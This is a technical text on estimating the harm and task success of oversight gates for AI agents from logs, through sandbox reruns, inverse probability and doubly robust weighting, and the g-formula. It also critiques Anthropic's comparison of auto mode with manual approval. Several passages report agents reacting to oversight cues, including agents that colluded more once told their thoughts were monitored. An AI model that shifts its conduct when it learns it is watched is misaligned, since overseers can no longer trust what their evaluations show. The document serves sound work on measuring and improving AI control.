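Longer episodes make the bounds wider, because each step is another chance for a refusal. Zhao and colleagues logged 600 sandbox episodes of up to 40 steps and replayed a retry gate and a stopping gate on them. When they cut every episode off after its first step, the retry gate matched the log in 77% of episodes. Over all 40 steps, it matched in 57%, and the bounds on harm were 4.3% and 47.3%. The estimate for the stopping gate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step onwards, apart from a few episodes with unknown outcomes.

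### Rerunning only the blocked episodes

An organisation can find out what happens after a refusal without testing the gate on live users. It saves the sandbox's state before a risky action, restores that state later, refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Only episodes that continue after a refusal need this rerun, because the log already covers the others.

In their largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried this with two retry gates and a single log of 7,200 episodes. The logging rule let every action run. The system saved a copy of the sandbox before each action that scored above a low cut-off, regardless of what either gate would have done. The looser gate would have refused at least one action in 14% of the episodes and the stricter gate in 41%. Both allowed two retries. The researchers reran each of these episodes once from its first refusal, unless the agent had no steps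 left. They fixed their predictions before reading the results of 7,200 live runs with each gate.

The decision rule, also fixed in advance, was to approve a gate if the 95% confidence bounds put harm at 25% or less and task success at 37% or more.

| Estimate of harm | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone, worst-case bounds | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
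| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Treating each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignoring the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Deleting refused actions, keeping the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because both ranges include the 25% limit. With the reruns, the looser gate failed the rule and the stricter one passed, and the live runs led to the same decisions.

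The uncertainty about the stricter gate comes from the 2,837 continuing episodes. Outcomes are known for the rest: 387 of the 4,271 agreeing episodes did harm, as did 23 of the 92 in which the first refusal came at the last permitted step, when the outcome was already final. Counting every continuing episode as harmful gives an upper bound of 3,247 of 7,200, or 45.1%. The lower bound assumes that the agent does nothing more after a refusal. About 310 of the continuing episodes had already done harm by then, so this bound is 10.0%, rather than the 5.7% that would come from counting none of them as harmful. In the reruns, 730 of the 2,837 were harmful, which gives an overall rate of 15.8%.

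The bottom three rows of the table are shortcuts that an analyst might take with the log alone. Treating each refusal as a stop assumes that the agent does no further harm, so it gives the lower bound on harm. An analyst who took this result at face value would have wrongly approved the looser gate and wrongly rejected the stricter one. The stricter gate would have failed on task success, because this shortcut counts every run in which the agent recovers from a refusal as a failure. Deleting the refused actions and keeping the rest of the recording happens to give the right decisions, but it overstates harm under both gates by more than two percentage points.

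An organisation may not need to rerun every blocked episode. About 2,530 of the continuing episodes under the stricter gate had done no harm before the refusal. The gate stays below the 25% limit as long as fewer than about 43% of these turn harmful, and in the reruns about 17% did. A modest random sample of reruns could have shown that the rate was below 43%. The success requirement was met by a much smaller margin, with a lower confidence bound of 38.9% against a floor of 37%, so checking it would have taken far more reruns.

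The reruns used 15% as many calls to the agent as running both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. But a full live test was larger than necessary. The reruns used half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten. Neither figure includes the calls used to make the log. With those included, the smaller live test would have needed about half as many calls as the log and reruns together, so the method saves calls when the log and the saved states already exist.

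The system also needed 441 GB of storage for the 16,456 copies of the sandbox it saved. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a family of threshold gates, the organisation needs a copy only before an action that scores higher than every earlier action in the episode. In the four-action example, no threshold gate could first block the action that scores 0.30, because any gate strict enough to block it would already have blocked the one that scores 0.97. Saving only the copies needed for these gates would have reduced the number of copies to 6,332 and the storage to 173 GB.

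### Restoring the state faithfully

A rerun is reliable only if the files, the agent's context and its remaining budget of steps are restored to what they were in the original episode. Zhao and colleagues compared the files in each restored sandbox with the originals, but did not check any other part of the restored state. In an earlier version of their protocol, all ten trial restorations to later points in an episode failed the file check.

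In all four comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns predicted. For the two gates in the table, the 90% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero, so the restored runs were probably a little too favourable. This didn't matter here because neither gate was close to the limit on harm. In general, possible restoration error reduces the margin between a gate's true harm and the limit. If the error is as large as that margin, no number of reruns can certify the gate. For the stricter gate, this would happen if restored runs could understate the harm rate after a refusal by about 26 percentage points.

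Starting from a clean state instead of the saved one can cause a much larger error. In another of their experiments, a second agent continued work that a first agent had begun, and it did harm in 11.5% of cases. On the same tasks in a fresh sandbox, it did harm in 17.8%. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, the rate was just under 12%.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail, uses a stricter check. Before changing anything, it re-executes all the earlier actions from the beginning and requires every result to match the record byte for byte. It then lets the agent continue afresh five times from a replacement action and, as a placebo, five times from the original action at the same step. Without the placebo, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the change. The same control would suit a retry gate, with the refusal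 in one set of reruns and the original action in the other.

Some work of this kind does not report such checks. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), the system REFLECT resumes recorded conversations without measuring how faithful the replay is, and Causal Agent Replay does not report how often a restored agent repeats its recorded actions.

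The number of reruns needed per episode depends on the question. One rerun of each blocked episode is enough to estimate average harm over thousands of episodes, because random variation between runs averages out. Estimating the chance of success at each point within a single episode takes many more reruns. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) needed an average of 331 continuations per recorded run to do this.

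### New models and announced gates

A new model is harder to evaluate than a new gate because it can deviate at any step, including the first. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds of 99 episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99 under the same conditions, so the recordings were sound. But after a change to the low-level code that runs the original model, it reproduced only two. Replay therefore could not show whether the new model was more or less harmful, and the organisation would have to run it on the tasks from the start.

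The assumption that the agent does not anticipate the gate can fail if a single sentence in the prompt mentions the gate. In a further experiment, the researchers ran 400 sandbox tasks under three conditions: no gate, a stopping gate that the prompt didn't mention, and the same gate announced in the prompt. The unannounced gate stopped 153 runs, which was consistent with the replay prediction. The announced gate stopped 181, about seven percentage points more than replay predicted. Ten runs did harm in each condition, so announcing the gate led to more interruptions without any visible gain in safety. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent knowing about the gate from the effect of simply changing its prompt.

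Other experiments suggest that the direction of such effects is hard to predict. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their group chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of these posts reported a faulty test, as if the agents saw the auditor as someone they could report it to. In the market simulations in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one condition, agents whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded more after learning that someone would monitor their thoughts.

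The first refusal shows the agent that a retry gate is present. This doesn't undermine the method within one episode, because the refusal is the first deviation from the log and the rerun includes the agent's response to it. But an agent that keeps a memory between episodes could learn to expect the gate and change its behaviour before the next refusal. Its early steps would then differ from those in the log, and reruns from the old saved states would start from situations that the agent no longer reaches in the same way. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to bound the risk from agents that recognise oversight. Paired runs with and without the cue, as in the 400-task experiment, can at least show whether the agent reacts to it.

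## One decision at a time: weighting and outcome models

An organisation can rerun a case only if it can save and restore the state. The shop's refunds involve real customers, so it can't process them a second time under another rule. But each refund involves only one escalation decision, and the logging rule made that decision partly at random. The log therefore contains both reviewed and unreviewed refunds in every risk class, and the analyst can use them to estimate harm under rules the shop never used.

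### Inverse probability weighting

To evaluate the rule that sends every medium- and high-risk refund to review, the analyst first keeps only the refunds whose logged decisions match the rule. These are the unreviewed low-risk refunds and the reviewed medium- and high-risk ones. That leaves 7,810 of the 10,000 refunds, but in the wrong proportions. The logging rule sent only a fifth of the medium-risk refunds to review, so the 500 that remain must represent 2,500. The analyst therefore counts each of them five times, which is one over the escalation probability of 0.20, and weights the other classes the same way.

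| Risk class | Target decision | Refunds kept | Harmful | Weight | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No review | 6,860 | 34.3 | 1/0.98 = 1.02 | 35 |
| Medium | Review | 500 | 5.0 | 1/0.20 = 5 | 25 |
| High | Review | 450 | 22.5 | 1/0.90 = 1.11 | 25 |

The weighted total is 85 harmful refunds in 10,000, so the estimated policy value for harm is 0.85%. The estimates from the same log are 1.6% for a rule that reviews only high-risk refunds and 2.85% for no review.

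The 1.6% is almost exactly the logging rule's harm rate, but the logging rule needed 1,090 reviews and the high-risk rule would need 500. The logging rule let 50 high-risk refunds through without review, and reviewing them would have prevented about as much harm as its 640 reviews of low- and medium-risk refunds did. The medium-risk reviews were still needed to estimate from the log what reviewing that class achieves.

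In general, the estimator is

V̂_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σ [ 1{A_i = π(L_i)} / p_i ] × Y_i,

where L_i is the history of case i, A_i is the logged decision, Y_i is the outcome, and p_i is the probability with which the logging rule made the decision it did. The indicator 1{A_i = π(L_i)} is 1 if the target rule would have made the same decision and 0 otherwise. (If the target rule also involves a random draw, its own probability of making the logged decision replaces the indicator.)

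To see why this works, let p be the probability that the logging rule makes the target rule's decision in cases with a given history. Positivity means that p is above zero. On average, a share p of these cases is kept, and weighting each kept case by 1/p restores the group to its full size. By consistency, the recorded outcomes of the kept cases are those that follow from the target decision. By exchangeability, their average is what the whole group would have had under that decision. Averaging over all groups in proportion to their size gives V(π).

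The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the method with an invented trial of heart transplants in 20 patients. The 12 patients in critical condition have a 75% chance of a transplant, and the other eight have a 50% chance. Seven of the 13 patients who get a transplant die, compared with three of the seven who don't, so the raw death rate is 26% higher with a transplant. After weighting, both rates are exactly 50%, so the raw difference was entirely due to confounding by indication.

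The refund calculation uses expected counts, but the counts in a real log would vary around them. The standard error of the 0.85% estimate is about 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.1%. Two thirds of the variance comes from the medium-risk class, where about five harmful refunds each have a weight of five.

### Self-normalised weights

The weights should average 1 across the whole log, counting the discarded cases as 0, but in any one log the average will be a little higher or lower. Suppose the shop reviewed 540 medium-risk refunds instead of 500. With a weight of 5, they stand for 2,700 refunds, although the class has only 2,500, and the weights add up to 10,200 instead of 10,000. At the same harm rates, the estimate for harm rises slightly, to 0.87%. The same weights give an estimate of 101.1% for the share of harmless refunds.

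Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1{A_i = π(L_i)} / p_i.

This gives 0.85% harmful and 99.15% harmless. Swaminathan and Joachims point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the result always lies within the range of the observed outcomes. It is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. The method needs no tuning and is often the default choice, according to *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024). In the simulations of *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), however, self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and slightly increased the error in still others.

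### Outcome models

The analyst can also use the log to predict what would have happened to each refund. An outcome model m̂(L, a) estimates the average outcome for cases with history L after decision a, where a is 1 for review and 0 for no review. The analyst fits the model to the logged cases, then averages its predictions for the decisions the target rule would make:

V̂_OM(π) = (1/n) Σ m̂(L_i, π(L_i)).

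Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call this the direct method. In the shop, the simplest good model is the table of harm rates by risk class and review status. For the rule that reviews medium and high risk, the estimate is 0.5% of 7,000, plus 1% of 2,500, plus 5% of 500, which again comes to 85. The result matches the weighting estimate because the two methods are algebraically the same when there are only a few classes and the observed shares are used as escalation probabilities.

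The two methods give different estimates when histories are too varied for a table and the analyst has to fit a regression or a machine-learning model. The model-based estimate doesn't use large weights, so it usually varies less from one log to another. But the model may be wrong, and more data won't fix it if its form is wrong. Dudík and colleagues also point out that the analyst usually fits the model without regard to the target rule, so it may be most accurate for decisions that the target rule never makes. In the shop, most medium-risk refunds in the log went unreviewed, so a model could fit that class well overall and still predict poorly what happens after review.

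### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted cases to correct them:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ { m̂(L_i, π(L_i)) + [ 1{A_i = π(L_i)} / p̂_i ] × [ Y_i − m̂(L_i, A_i) ] }.

Here p̂_i is the known or estimated probability of the logged decision. The last bracket is the outcome model's prediction error on a logged case. If the outcome model is right, these errors average zero and the weights don't matter. If the probabilities are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are on average, and adding them removes the bias.

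Two mistakes an analyst could make with the shop's data show how this works. In the first, the analyst's outcome model ignores the risk class, so it predicts the raw harm rates of 2.5% for every reviewed refund and 1.5% for every unreviewed one. In the second, the analyst has lost the record of the rule version and assumes that every refund had the same 10.9% chance of review. The rule that reviews medium-risk and high-risk refunds has a true value of 0.85%, and the estimates for it are as follows.

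| What is wrong | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Outcome model | 1.78% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Escalation probabilities | 0.85% | 2.91% | 0.85% |
| Both | 1.78% | 2.91% | 1.35% |

The bad outcome model also reverses the ranking of the rules, because it predicts only 1.45% harm with no review. The bad probabilities are at least detectable, because the weights average 1.64 instead of 1.

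Dudík and colleagues derive the exact bias of the doubly robust estimator. For a decision the target rule would make, let Δ be the outcome model's error and ρ the true probability of the decision divided by the assumed one. The bias is the average of (1 − ρ) × Δ over the cases, while the outcome model alone has a bias equal to the average of Δ. If the probabilities are off by 10% and the predictions by two percentage points, the doubly robust estimator's bias is only about 0.2 points.

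The product can also be larger than either error suggests. In the last row of the table, the analyst assumes a review probability of 10.9% for high-risk refunds instead of the true 90%, so ρ is about 8. The outcome model predicts 2.5% harm for these refunds after review, but the true rate is 5%. The correction has the right sign but is about eight times too large, so it raises the estimate for this class to about 23%. The overall figure of 1.35% looks tolerable only because errors in the other classes partly cancel this one.

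Weighting is already unbiased when the probabilities are right, so the purpose of adding an outcome model is to reduce noise. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets by hiding the results of all but one randomly chosen action per case. Over 500 repetitions, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error. A simple linear outcome model used alone was much more biased.

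An outcome model is likely to help less when the outcome is rare harm. By the variance formula in the same paper, even a perfect model of harm by risk class would remove less than 1% of the variance of the weighted estimate for reviewed medium-risk refunds. Nearly all of the noise comes from which individual refunds turn out to be harmful, and the model can't predict that. If the outcome is a success rate of 99%, the same kind of model removes about 99% of the variance, because most of the noise comes from how many cases the analyst happens to keep.

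### Known and estimated probabilities

A doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the logging probabilities or the outcome model is correct. For an escalation rule, the probabilities are easier to get right than the outcome model, which has to be estimated. The organisation wrote the rule and can log the probability at each decision, which Dudík and colleagues call perfect logging. ρ is then exactly 1, and the bias is zero however bad the outcome model is.

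Known probabilities also guarantee exchangeability, because the random draw that picks medium-risk refunds for review can't depend on anything else about them. An analyst who estimates the probabilities has to assume exchangeability, even if the model fits the recorded decisions well.

Estimating the review probability can still be useful once the inputs to the rule are known. In the log with 540 medium-risk reviews, the observed share is 21.6% of the 2,500 medium-risk refunds. Weighting those reviews by 1/0.216 restores the class to exactly 2,500 refunds and brings the harm estimate back to 0.85%. This is safe because the analyst knows that the rule used only the risk class.

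Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a language-model health coach that chose at each turn whether to use a tool and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Seven students rated 280 of its turns. The researchers had to reconstruct the probabilities of these choices by fitting models of how the coach made them. They then used self-normalised and doubly robust estimates to compare other rules for choosing. For tool use, the fitted probabilities had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 0.20 into 0.36 or 0.04, which would change the weight from 5 to about 2.8 or 25.

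Always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.30 on their combined scale, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Never using one had an estimated value of 0.04, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.20. The pilot had too few users to show which rule is better. Ozolcer and Bae also treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim to have estimated a rule's value over a whole conversation.

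Weighting fails more completely when the "decision" is an entire piece of text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts, weighting whole responses by how likely each configuration was to produce them. Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of configurations correctly 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Stabilising the weights raised this only to 47%, even though the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information) then looked adequate. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated model judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly, and adding the weighted log data in a doubly robust estimator did not improve on this.

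The main cause was that one model rarely writes what another would. But an escalation rule has only two options at each decision, so a log can easily contain many examples of both. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that weighting may still work when there are few options, such as when choosing a tool.

### Manual and automatic approval in Claude Code

When users choose the kind of oversight themselves, the escalation probability is unknown. This applies to Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of Claude Code's classifier-run auto mode with manual approval by the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval contained serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

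The sessions date from May and June 2026. Anthropic drew them from sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of harm, where 0 was a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was damage to production such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two percentages are the shares of sessions with a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested.

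Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, and says its research "suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions" than manual mode. This is a causal claim, but the post gives no session counts or confidence intervals and describes no adjustment for differences between the two groups.

The gap measures the effect of the mode only if the manual and auto sessions were alike in everything else that affects harm. This is doubtful because users chose their mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, describes a default that asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans only on 14 August, after the study period. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users already thought this way in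 May and June, the sessions that could damage production would have been concentrated in manual mode.

A difference in tasks could produce the whole gap. Suppose the mode had no effect, and serious harm occurred in 10% of flagged sessions that touched production and 1% of the others. If 59% of manual sessions and 16% of auto sessions touched production (these shares are invented), the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more opportunities to do harm, so comparing sessions of equal length might favour auto mode even more.

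The restriction to flagged sessions causes a separate problem that would remain even if Anthropic had assigned the modes at random. A flag depends on what happens during a session, and that depends on the mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and all 63 are flagged. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if attempts that the classifier blocked also raised flags. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to publish the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If that share was more than 2.6 times as high in auto mode as in manual mode, flagged sessions with serious harm made up a larger share of all auto sessions than of all manual sessions.

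Part of the gap may also reflect actions in manual mode that nobody reviewed. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside. That is a real advantage for a company choosing a default, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see. Sessions can also mix the two modes, because auto mode falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. If Anthropic counted those sessions as manual, it moved some of the most troublesome auto sessions into the manual group.

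The flagged sessions are consistent with a large benefit from auto mode, but they can't establish its size, or even that there is one. Anthropic's separate experiment with paid testers avoids self-selection, but it took place in a test environment. Weighting could improve the comparison of real sessions if the logs recorded what users knew when they chose a mode, such as the type of task and whether the agent had access to production. The change of default allows another comparison, because it moved many users into auto mode for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Anthropic could compare all sessions shortly before and after 14 August, whatever their mode and whether or not the pipeline flagged them, provided that nothing else important changed at the same time.

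## Inputs that change during an episode: the g-formula and weighted thresholds

Each refund in the weighting example involved one decision. Many episodes contain several, and an early review can change the risk scores that later decisions depend on. For instance, if a reviewer corrects the agent's reading of a customer's file, the agent's next proposals will probably be safer. A changing input, here the score, then affects both later escalation and the outcome, and earlier escalation affects that input. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding, and the textbook *Causal Inference* also calls it treatment-confounder feedback. Comparing cases with the same score worked for single refunds, but it gives the wrong answer here.

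### Two reviews in one episode

Suppose the shop's agent handles a complaint by summarizing the dispute and then proposing a payment, which gets a high or low risk score (the figures here are invented). The logging rule sends half of the summaries, chosen at random, to a reviewer. Reviewers correct mistakes in the summaries, so the payment scores high in 20% of episodes where the summary was reviewed and 60% of episodes where it wasn't. The rule then sends high-scoring payments to a reviewer with probability 0.8 and low-scoring ones with probability 0.2. A high-scoring payment does harm 50% of the time if it isn't reviewed and 10% of the time if it is. A low-scoring payment does harm 5% of the time either way.

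In 10,000 episodes, the expected counts are as follows, with harmful episodes in brackets.

| Summary reviewed | Payment score | Payment reviewed | Payment not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 800 (80) | 200 (100) |
| Yes | Low | 800 (40) | 3,200 (160) |
| No | High | 2,400 (240) | 600 (300) |
| No | Low | 400 (20) | 1,600 (80) |

The shop wants to know how much harm the first review would prevent if nobody reviewed payments. From the rates above, the true harm rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% with the first review and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32% without it, so the review prevents 18 percentage points of harm. The analyst has only the table, and the two most obvious ways to estimate the effect from it both give the wrong answer.

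One approach is to compare unreviewed payments with the same score, but this misses the effect of summary reviews. A summary review prevents harm only by lowering the score, and this comparison holds the score fixed. Among high-scoring payments, 100 of 200 did harm after a summary review and 300 of 600 did harm without one, which is 50% in both cases. Among low-scoring payments, both rates are 5%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that reviewing summaries achieves nothing. A regression that includes the score has the same fault.

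The other is to ignore the score and compare all the unreviewed payments. Of these, 260 of 3,400 (7.6%) did harm after a summary review, and 380 of 2,200 (17.3%) did harm without one. This comparison correctly shows less harm after a summary review, but the difference is less than 10 percentage points instead of 18, and both rates are far too low. The logging rule sent most of the high-scoring payments to review, so few remain in the comparison. Without a summary review, 60% of all payments scored high, but only 27% of the unreviewed ones did.

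The analyst therefore has to use the score to correct for the second escalation decision, without holding the score fixed when measuring the effect of the first. Holding such an input fixed can also create a false association through an unrecorded cause, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose half of the customers are dishonest and the log doesn't show which. After a summary review, 5% of honest customers' payments and 35% of dishonest customers' payments score high. Without a review, the figures are 50% and 70%. The averages are still 20% with a review and 60% without. But dishonest customers now account for 88% of the high-scoring payments after a review and only 58% without one. If their claims do more harm, the first review will seem to increase harm among high-scoring payments, even though it made no payment worse.

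James Robins described the problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), using the example of arsenic exposure in a copper smelter. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, and earlier exposure may have caused their poor health. Standard analyses can then underestimate the harm of exposure whether or not they adjust for leaving work. Using his method, Robins found that arsenic raised deaths from all causes and from lung cancer, which the standard methods missed.

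### The g-formula

Robins's solution, the g-formula, uses the harm rates within each score level but averages them over the scores that would follow from the first decision. For the two-step example, with L₂ for the payment score and a₁ and a₂ for the two decisions, it is

P(harm under a₁, a₂) = Σ_l P(L₂ = l | A₁ = a₁) × P(harm | A₁ = a₁, L₂ = l, A₂ = a₂).

The analyst can get every term on the right-hand side from the table. To find P(L₂ = l | A₁ = a₁), they count all the payments that followed each first decision, including those that went to review.

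- With a summary review: (1,000/5,000) × (100/200) + (4,000/5,000) × (160/3,200) = 0.10 + 0.04 = 14%.
- Without a summary review: (3,000/5,000) × (300/600) + (2,000/5,000) × (80/1,600) = 0.30 + 0.02 = 32%.

The second decision can also depend on the score, as under an escalation rule. The analyst then uses the harm rate for reviewed payments where the rule would escalate and the rate for unreviewed payments elsewhere. This gives the shop four options to compare.

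| Rule | Harm | Reviews per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 32% | 0 |
| Every summary | 14% | 100 |
| High-scoring payments only | 8% | 60 |
| Every summary and high-scoring payments | 6% | 120 |

Reviewing summaries prevents 18 harmful episodes per 100 if the shop reviews nothing else, but only two more if it also reviews high-scoring payments. Reviewing only the payments prevents more harm than reviewing only the summaries and takes 40% less work.

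The review load needs the same calculation as harm. If the shop stopped reviewing summaries, it would have to review 60 payments per 100 episodes. A simple count of the log gives only 40, because the log contains 4,000 high-scoring payments in 10,000 episodes. That count is too low because half of the logged episodes had a summary review, which lowered the scores.

For an episode with T decisions, the formula becomes

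V(π) = Σ E[Y | l₁, …, l_T, a₁, …, a_T] × Π_t P(l_t | l₁, …, l_{t−1}, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

The sum covers every possible sequence of inputs, and each a_t is the decision that the target rule π would make at that point. The formula requires consistency, sequential exchangeability and positivity at every step. In the shop, sequential exchangeability holds because escalation depends only on the score and a random draw. It would still hold with the dishonest customers, since honesty is not one of the variables the rule uses.

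The possible sequences soon become too numerous to tabulate, so the analyst fits models instead. One model predicts the next score from the earlier scores and decisions, and another predicts harm from the whole sequence. To simulate an episode, the analyst draws a first score, applies the target rule to it, draws the next score from the first model, and repeats these steps until the episode ends. The average predicted harm over many simulated episodes is the parametric g-formula's estimate of V(π). *Comparative effectiveness of dynamic treatment regimes* (Young, Cain and colleagues, 2011) used this method to compare rules for starting HIV treatment.

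If both the logging rule and the target rule use only the scores and random draws, the analyst can use a model of how scores change after each decision and a model of harm, without modeling the agent's text. This makes the method more practical for AI agents. But errors in the score model affect every later step of the simulation and can accumulate over a long episode.

### Weighting whole episodes

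The analyst can get the same answer without modelling scores or harm by weighting each episode by the inverse of the probability of its whole sequence of decisions. To estimate harm with a summary review and no payment review, the analyst keeps the 3,400 episodes with those two decisions. An episode with a high-scoring payment had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of getting both decisions, so its weight is 10. An episode with a low-scoring payment had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its weight is 2.5.

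| Decisions | Payment score | Episodes kept (harmful) | Weight | Weighted episodes (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary reviewed, payment not | High | 200 (100) | 10 | 2,000 (1,000) |
| Summary reviewed, payment not | Low | 3,200 (160) | 2.5 | 8,000 (400) |
| Neither reviewed | High | 600 (300) | 10 | 6,000 (3,000) |
| Neither reviewed | Low | 1,600 (80) | 2.5 | 4,000 (200) |

The weighted harm rates are 1,400 in 10,000, or 14%, and 3,200 in 10,000, or 32%. In general, the weight of an episode is

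w = Π_t 1{A_t = π(H_t)} / p_t,

where H_t is the history at step t and p_t is the probability of the logged decision. (These products can become very small in long episodes, which makes the weights very large.)

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) explains a weight of four as four copies of the same person in an imaginary population. In that population, the recorded risk factors no longer influence who gets treatment, so the analyst can compare the groups directly. This avoids the earlier mistake because weighting removes the score's influence on the second decision but keeps the first decision's effect on the score. In the weighted table, high scores make up 20% of the episodes with a summary review and 60% of those without one.

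A marginal structural model describes the average potential outcome as a function of the treatment or rule. It is "marginal" because it averages over the whole population, and "structural" because it concerns potential outcomes and not just observed associations. The model can be two numbers, such as 14% and 32%, when there are two rules, but it becomes a curve when there are many thresholds.

Weighting needs only the logged escalation probabilities, whereas the g-formula needs models of how the agent behaves. Doubly robust versions combine the two.

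### Copying each episode to every threshold

An organisation usually wants to compare many thresholds, and one logged episode can be evidence about several of them. Suppose an episode has three actions with risk scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the logging rule reviewed only the last. Because a threshold rule reviews only actions with scores above θ, the log is consistent with any θ that is at least 0.6 and below 0.8. A lower threshold would have sent the second action to review, and a higher one would have left the third unreviewed.

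*Evaluating epoetin dosing strategies using observational longitudinal data* (2015), a study of anaemia treatment in kidney patients, handles this by cloning. The analyst copies the record once for each rule and drops each copy at the first decision that departs from its rule. The example episode has the following copies.

| θ | First action (0.3, not reviewed) | Second action (0.6, not reviewed) | Third action (0.8, reviewed) |
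|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Dropped | – | – |
| 0.5 | Kept | Dropped | – |
| 0.7 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 0.9 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

More generally, an episode matches every threshold from its highest unreviewed score up to, but not including, its lowest reviewed score. If the highest unreviewed score equals or exceeds the lowest reviewed score, the episode matches no threshold. This happens, for example, when a random draw sends an action scoring 0.3 to review and lets one scoring 0.6 through.

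The analyst drops a copy at the first deviation, the point where replaying a retry gate would require a rerun. Weighting replaces the dropped copy with other logged episodes that had a similar history and in which the logging rule happened to make the target rule's decision. If the log contains refusals, the analyst can therefore use it to see how the agent responds to them without any reruns.

Dropping copies without weighting would repeat the second mistake in the two-step example. The logging rule usually reviews high scores, and those reviews depart from the rule of a copy with a high threshold, so such copies remain mainly when the episode has no high scores. The remaining episodes are therefore unusually safe. In the two-step example, those that remain under a rule of no review have a harm rate of 17.3%, but the true value is 32%.

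The weight corrects for this selection. Suppose the logging rule reviews scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The example episode then has a weight of 1 / (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), or about 2.8, for every threshold it matches. If the log records harm at each step, a copy can also contribute evidence before it is dropped. Its weight at each step is 1 divided by the product of the probabilities up to that step.

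*Timing of dialysis in acute kidney injury using routinely collected data* applies the same three steps of cloning, censoring (dropping copies) and weighting to 81 rules for starting dialysis, with 81 copies of each patient. An analyst could estimate harm separately under each rule, but few episodes may match a particular threshold closely enough to give a precise result. The usual solution is to fit a smooth curve through all the surviving copies, for instance

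log[ P(harm) / (1 − P(harm)) ] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂θ²,

using the weights in the regression. Evidence about θ = 0.65 and θ = 0.75 then also contributes to the estimate at 0.70.

The extra copies don't add independent evidence. With 31 thresholds, 10,000 episodes become 310,000 copies, and a standard error that treated the copies as separate episodes would be too small. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of whole episodes, keeping all of each episode's copies together, and measures how much the results vary.

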